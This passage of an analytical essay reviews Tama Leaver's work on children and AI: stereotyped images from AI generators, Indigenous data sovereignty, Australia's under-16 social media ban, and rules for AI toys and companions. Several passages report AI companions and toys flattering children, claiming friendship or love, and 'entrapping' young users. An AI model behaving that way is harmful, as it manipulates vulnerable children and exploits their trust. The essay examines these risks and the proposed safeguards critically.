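Leaver has also studied what these systems produce. In May 2024 he and Srdarov entered 55 short prompts, such as "An Australian mother", into five image generators: Adobe Firefly, Dream Studio, Dall-E 3, Meta AI and Midjourney. They used the default settings and kept the first image or images each tool returned, about 700 in all. Leaver and Srdarov's *'Australiana' images made by AI are racist and full of tired cliches* (2025) summarises the results.

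The tools were more likely to refuse prompts containing "child" or "children". Leaver and Srdarov take this as a sign that some companies treat children as a risk category. These companies have good reason to be cautious, since Human Rights Watch reports that people have used LAION-trained tools to make sexual images of children.

The typical family in the pictures was white, suburban and heterosexual. Mothers were mostly blonde and held babies in tidy living rooms, though Firefly showed only Asian mothers. Fathers were all white and usually outdoors, and some held wildlife instead of a child. One had an iguana, which isn't native to Australia. None of the tools showed a First Nations mother unless the prompt asked for one.

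The absence of First Nations mothers is weaker evidence than it may seem. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people make up about 4% of Australia's population, so about 44% of random sets of 20 Australian mothers would include none. With 55 prompts and five tools, the study has only two or three images for each combination, which is too few to measure how often a tool produces a particular kind of person.

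The pictures of houses are more convincing. Meta AI drew "an Australian's house" as a brick home with a lawn and a swimming pool. It drew "an Aboriginal Australian's house" as a grass-roofed hut on red dirt, with a fire pit in front and "Aboriginal-style" designs on the walls. Leaver and Srdarov found similar differences in all five tools. Most Aboriginal Australians live in cities and regional towns, so the hut isn't even roughly typical of how they live.

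On 10 August 2025, three days after OpenAI released GPT-5, the researchers tried the two house prompts again in ChatGPT. The first produced a realistic redbrick house, and the second produced a cartoonish outback hut with a fire and a dot-painted sky. The stereotype could still appear after more than a year of updates. But they made only one picture per prompt with one product, which isn't enough to tell whether the problem had become rarer or how tools released since then behave. They also didn't test whether seeing such images changes how children think about their own or other families.

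Leaver and Srdarov suspect that cultural clichés are "a feature rather than a bug" of these tools, because developers train them on labelled pictures. Firefly's results count somewhat against this. The mothers in its images were no more representative than those in the other tools' images, but they were so different that a developer's choices must have a large effect.

### Indigenous data sovereignty

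Leaver and Srdarov decided not to publish the images that generative AI tools gave them for "typical Aboriginal Australian families". They objected to the racial stereotypes, and also thought the tools might have drawn on pictures of people who had died. Many First Nations peoples restrict the reproduction of such pictures during mourning. A family can ask a website to take a photo down for that period, but there is no similar way to withdraw it from a trained model.

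Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should own the data about them and control who can use it. As with entangled data, the information can concern a whole group, so one person's consent may not be enough. Leaver and Srdarov say the generated images clearly fail to respect this principle.

The images alone can't prove that, because a model could have learned to draw an outback hut from tourist brochures and cartoons. The LAION-5B findings are better evidence. Human Rights Watch found photos of children whom the captions identified as Anangu, Arrernte, Pitjantjatjara, Pintupi, Tiwi or Warlpiri. One showed toddlers dancing to a song in their own language, and another showed three boys wearing traditional body paint.

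To get rid of the huts, a developer could train a model on more photos of real Aboriginal families. This would probably make the pictures more accurate, but taking the photos without asking would also worsen the breach of data sovereignty. To avoid both problems, the developer would have to ask the communities first and accept that some might refuse.

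## Which safeguards does he favour, and would they work?

Leaver would rather change the products that children use than keep children away from them. He explained why on The Future Of in October 2025, two months before Australia's under-16 account ban took effect. The ban requires listed social media platforms, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Neither children who get around the ban nor their parents face a penalty.

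He described the ban as a response to parents' anxiety by a government that wanted to look as if it was doing something. The one clear benefit he expected was that platforms would be less able to track which disturbing videos a child watches and show her more of them. But she can still watch TikTok or YouTube without an account, and a platform that doesn't know she is 13 can't protect her. He also expected bullying and other harms to move to messaging apps, which the ban exempts.

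Leaver would prefer regulation that makes platforms suit the ages of their users. A 13-year-old on TikTok would never see a lot of what adults see, but she could still make videos and talk to people her own age. TikTok would have to know that she is 13, and establishing age is also the hardest part of enforcing the ban. Leaver points out that software can easily tell a 15-year-old from a 30-year-old but struggles to tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. Mistakes would do less damage under his plan, because a 16-year-old mistaken for someone younger would get a tamer feed, whereas under the ban she could lose her account.

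### Did children leave social media for chatbots?

Leaver also complained that the law was too narrow to cover generative AI, which he called "the space that kids are exploring the most today". He was probably exaggerating. In eSafety's surveys, 78% of 10- to 15-year-olds had used YouTube in the previous four weeks, which was as high as the share of 10- to 17-year-olds who had ever used an AI assistant. He worried that teenagers who left social media would turn to AI tools and end up with worse information.

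The best evidence on this comes from eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026). Researchers surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the ban and again about three months after it began. The children reported no significant change in how often they used AI chatbots, assistants or companions outside school.

This barely tests Leaver's prediction, because hardly any of the children had left social media. The share with an account on an age-restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but 81.5% still used at least one of these platforms, with or without an account. Only 3% of the sample, about 24 children, had gone from holding an account to not using the platforms at all. Even if all 24 had started using a chatbot every day, the share of daily users would have risen by only three percentage points.

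He was more accurate about messaging. The share of children who used messaging platforms at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, though eSafety says it is too early to know whether the ban caused this. He had also predicted that the first children to lose their accounts would be those who had given their real birth dates. When children who still had an account explained why, 37.1% said it listed them as 16 or older, but more (50.2%) said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age.

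Later surveys also found that most children were still using social media. *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that 85% of 12- to 15-year-olds were using it six months into the ban. According to AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026), the research company Pureprofile put the figure for under-16s at 78% and found that they were switching to platforms such as YouTube Kids and Discord.

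Meta said it had removed 1,536,000 accounts belonging to under-16s from Facebook and Instagram in Australia, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). One child can have several accounts, or open a new one after losing the first, so the figure doesn't show how many children left. Before Australia's social media ban began, Leaver complained that the law set no target, which would let politicians claim success whatever happened.

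The government defended the ban by comparing it to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison has some merit, because drinking laws may affect what parents allow even though teenagers still drink. In the eSafety study, the share of parents who felt pressure to conform to what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3%, and the share of children who thought most kids their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%. Leaver hadn't mentioned this kind of benefit.

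### Safety by design, and why a company would bother

Safety by design means testing for and reducing risks before a product is released. Leaver calls it a good starting place. For instance, the maker of a talking bear would first test it with three-year-olds. If the bear misheard "I'm sad", the maker would fix the problem or keep the bear off the market.

The maker would also have to decide how human the bear should seem. It could give the language model standing instructions not to say it loves a child, to send her to an adult when she is upset, and to end the conversation after 20 minutes. A second program can check each reply before the bear speaks it. Language models don't follow instructions perfectly, so the maker would still need to test the bear.

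Leaver and colleagues themselves raise the objection that companies that profit from long and intense use have little incentive to change. If that is right, asking them to adopt safety by design voluntarily won't achieve much.

In the podcast interview, Leaver discussed Instagram's announcement of a version for young people with limits like those of a PG-13 film, which came after it had resisted such changes for 15 years. He thought Australia's ban had helped to bring this about, because platforms feared that other countries would copy it. He was sorry that Australian teenagers would miss out. This is awkward for him, because by his own account the exclusion he opposes helped to produce the age-appropriate design he wants. A government that promised never to exclude anyone would need some other threat, such as large fines, to put pressure on companies.

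Meta also changed its AI characters under pressure. In January 2026, three months after announcing its parental controls, it went further and paused teenagers' access to the characters while it built a new version, though they could still use the Meta AI assistant. So a company whose business model is based on attention can still change. But the characters are a small part of Meta's business, and a company that sells only companions would find a similar pause much harder. The pause is also voluntary, so Meta can end it whenever it likes.

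Researchers at the University of Cambridge want tighter regulation of AI toys and safety kitemarks, which are British marks for products that have passed independent tests. MLex's *AI toys need regulation, new safety kitemarks, systemic impact study urges* (2026) summarises their recommendations, which include limits on a toy's ability to affirm friendship and labels about its suitability for a child's stage of development. The researchers also want toy developers to have access to generative AI models only if they follow the recommendations.

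This last proposal may be the best answer to the problem of incentives, because a toy maker can ignore advice but can't sell a talking bear without a language model. A maker could still get around the rule by using a model that anyone can download, so regulators would have to check the toys in the shops as well. Labels alone would do less, because an untraceable maker, like that of the plush toy the BBC tested, is unlikely to apply for a kitemark. For labels to work, shops would have to refuse toys without one.

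### Rules for companions and for data

Australia already has some rules for AI companions. On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent notices to four companion services asking how they were meeting the government's safety expectations. eSafety found that none of the four had meaningful age checks, and its commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said companions were "entrapping and entrancing impressionable young minds". Since 9 March 2026, industry codes have also required companion services to keep sexually explicit and self-harm material from children, using age checks where necessary.

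These codes deal with only part of what worries Leaver. They cover what a companion says about sex or self-harm, but a companion could avoid both subjects and still tell a lonely 12-year-old that it is her best friend. The Cambridge proposal to limit claims of friendship is closer to his concern, but it applies to toys.

For data, the main reform is the Children's Online Privacy Code, which Leaver expected to start at the end of 2026 after years of preparation. Australia's privacy regulator must put it in place by 10 December 2026. The code is meant to specify how online services that children are likely to use must apply the country's existing privacy principles. Leaver would balance privacy against access to technology, because he reads the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child as giving children a right to both. A service that met its privacy duties by shutting out everyone under 18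 would deny children their right to access.

Such a code could help with chatbots, since 32% of the children in eSafety's survey who had used an assistant or companion had shared personal or potentially sensitive information with it. A rule against keeping or reusing these conversations would protect a child without requiring her to understand a privacy policy. The code would also have to cover what other people disclose about her, such as the photos her father posts and the stories her friend tells a chatbot.

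### What schools and families can do

Schools could address the last of the nine challenges Leaver listed for AoIR by teaching what he calls critical AI literacy, as well as how to operate the tools. A class might compare a chatbot's answer with a reliable source, find out what the company keeps from the conversation, and discuss whether the task needed AI.

Leaver says the best use of the years before 16 would be a "massive investment" in digital literacy. Schools would let students practise in simulated online situations, so that they don't arrive on social media at 16 with no idea what to do. He had seen only hints of the funding this would need.

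Schools also don't know much about what works. The University of Sydney's *Australia lacks evidence on GenAI in schools, landmark global review finds* (2026) describes a review of 271 studies from more than 45 countries, which found little Australian evidence to guide decisions about generative AI in classrooms. Teenagers who understand how chatbot sycophancy works may still enjoy the flattery, and lessons for teenagers would come too late for a three-year-old with a talking toy bear.

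Leaver and his co-authors recommend that young children play with AI toys only alongside a parent or another trusted adult. The adult can correct the toy when it mishears, explain to the child that it isn't alive, and switch it off, but can't stop it from sending recordings to a company unless the maker has provided a setting for that.

Many parents wouldn't sit with their child the whole time. Part of the appeal of a toy that talks back is surely that it occupies the child while the parent does something else, such as cooking dinner. BSI (2026), the British standards organisation, surveyed 1,000 UK parents and found that over half would allow unsupervised use of AI toys or devices, although 65% were concerned that AI toys could replace real friendships.

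Leaver advises adults to keep talking with older children. He stressed that children who get around the ban haven't broken the law, and said the worst outcome would be for them to lose the confidence to tell an adult about something upsetting. In a guide for teenagers, Angus and Leaver likewise asked adults to listen and to take the loss of an online community seriously.

Early evidence suggests he was right to worry. Among children who had used social media in the previous four weeks, the share whose parents didn't know rose from 23.3% before the ban to 33.3% three months after it began, according to eSafety. Some children may have become more secretive, or some parents may have assumed that the ban had stopped their children from using social media. Parents' awareness of their children's AI use didn't change significantly.

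Finally, Leaver wants governments and researchers to consult children. He said young people had very little voice in the ban, and that at government events in South Australia and New South Wales its supporters spoke on the main stage while critics spoke in breakout rooms that weren't streamed. According to the ARC Centre of Excellence for the Digital Child, his 2025 report with Srdarov calls for research into whether and how children want to use AI tools. Discussing European research in LSE's *New report underlines how AI is already a major part of childhood*, Mariya Stoilova says children are asking for "guidance, skills and safeguards", not bans.

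Consultation doesn't settle what a government should do when children and adults disagree. According to eSafety, children in the Australian study said the right age to have a social media account was 13.6 on average, while parents said 15.2.

### How much evidence should a safeguard need?

Leaver sets a high standard of evidence for the ban. He traces the policy partly to *The Anxious Generation*, a 2024 book by the American social psychologist Jonathan Haidt. On The Future Of, he accused Haidt of making correlation and causation "look like the same thing", and of blaming social media for all of young people's anxiety while ignoring other reasons for it, such as climate change. This isn't quite fair, because Haidt also blames the decline of unsupervised play, and he cites both correlations and experiments in which people cut down on social media.

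Leaver's warnings about AI would mostly not meet the standard he applies to Haidt. He and his co-authors admit there is little evidence that AI toys make children lonely, and he cited no study for his warning about flattery and mental health. Climate change and politics could make teenagers anxious whether they use TikTok or a chatbot.

He has a reasonable defence, though he doesn't spell it out. Haidt offers an explanation for what has already happened to a generation, while Leaver and his co-authors mostly say what may happen. The measures they ask for would also take less away from children, and it makes sense to demand stronger evidence for measures that take away more. A three-year-old loses very little if her toy bear no longer says it loves her, but a 15-year-old who loses Instagram may lose touch with her friends.

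This defence doesn't cover his prediction that losing social media could be "really traumatic" for some teenagers. That is also a causal claim about mental health, and it is no better established than Haidt's. Three months into the ban, 65.4% of children said it had had no impact on them, and most reported little or no change in their wellbeing. These results don't refute him, because most children still had access to social media, and the rural teenagers he was most worried about may have fared differently.

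The same reasoning could justify stricter rules for toys than Leaver and his co-authors propose. In January 2026 the California state senator Steve Padilla proposed a four-year moratorium on toys with companion chatbots. Small children can do without these toys for four years, and researchers could use the time to study whether they help or harm children. If the toys turned out to help children learn language, some children would have missed out, but they would still have had parents, books and ordinary teddies. Leaver's main objection to the social media ban, that it takes away a teenager's community, hardly applies to a three-year-old's toy.

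Common Sense Media also gives stricter advice. Klein (2026), in *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*, reported that it recommends no AI toys for children under 5 and "extreme caution" for parents of children aged 6 to 13. For the youngest children, avoiding AI toys seems more realistic than constant supervision, which many parents won't provide.

The group also advises that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. It is harder to argue that this would do little harm, because some isolated teenagers may be getting support from a companion that they can't find elsewhere. The advice also doesn't cover the many personal conversations that children have with AI assistants. Leaver's approach of changing the product is more likely to reach children in those conversations, if someone can make companies do it.
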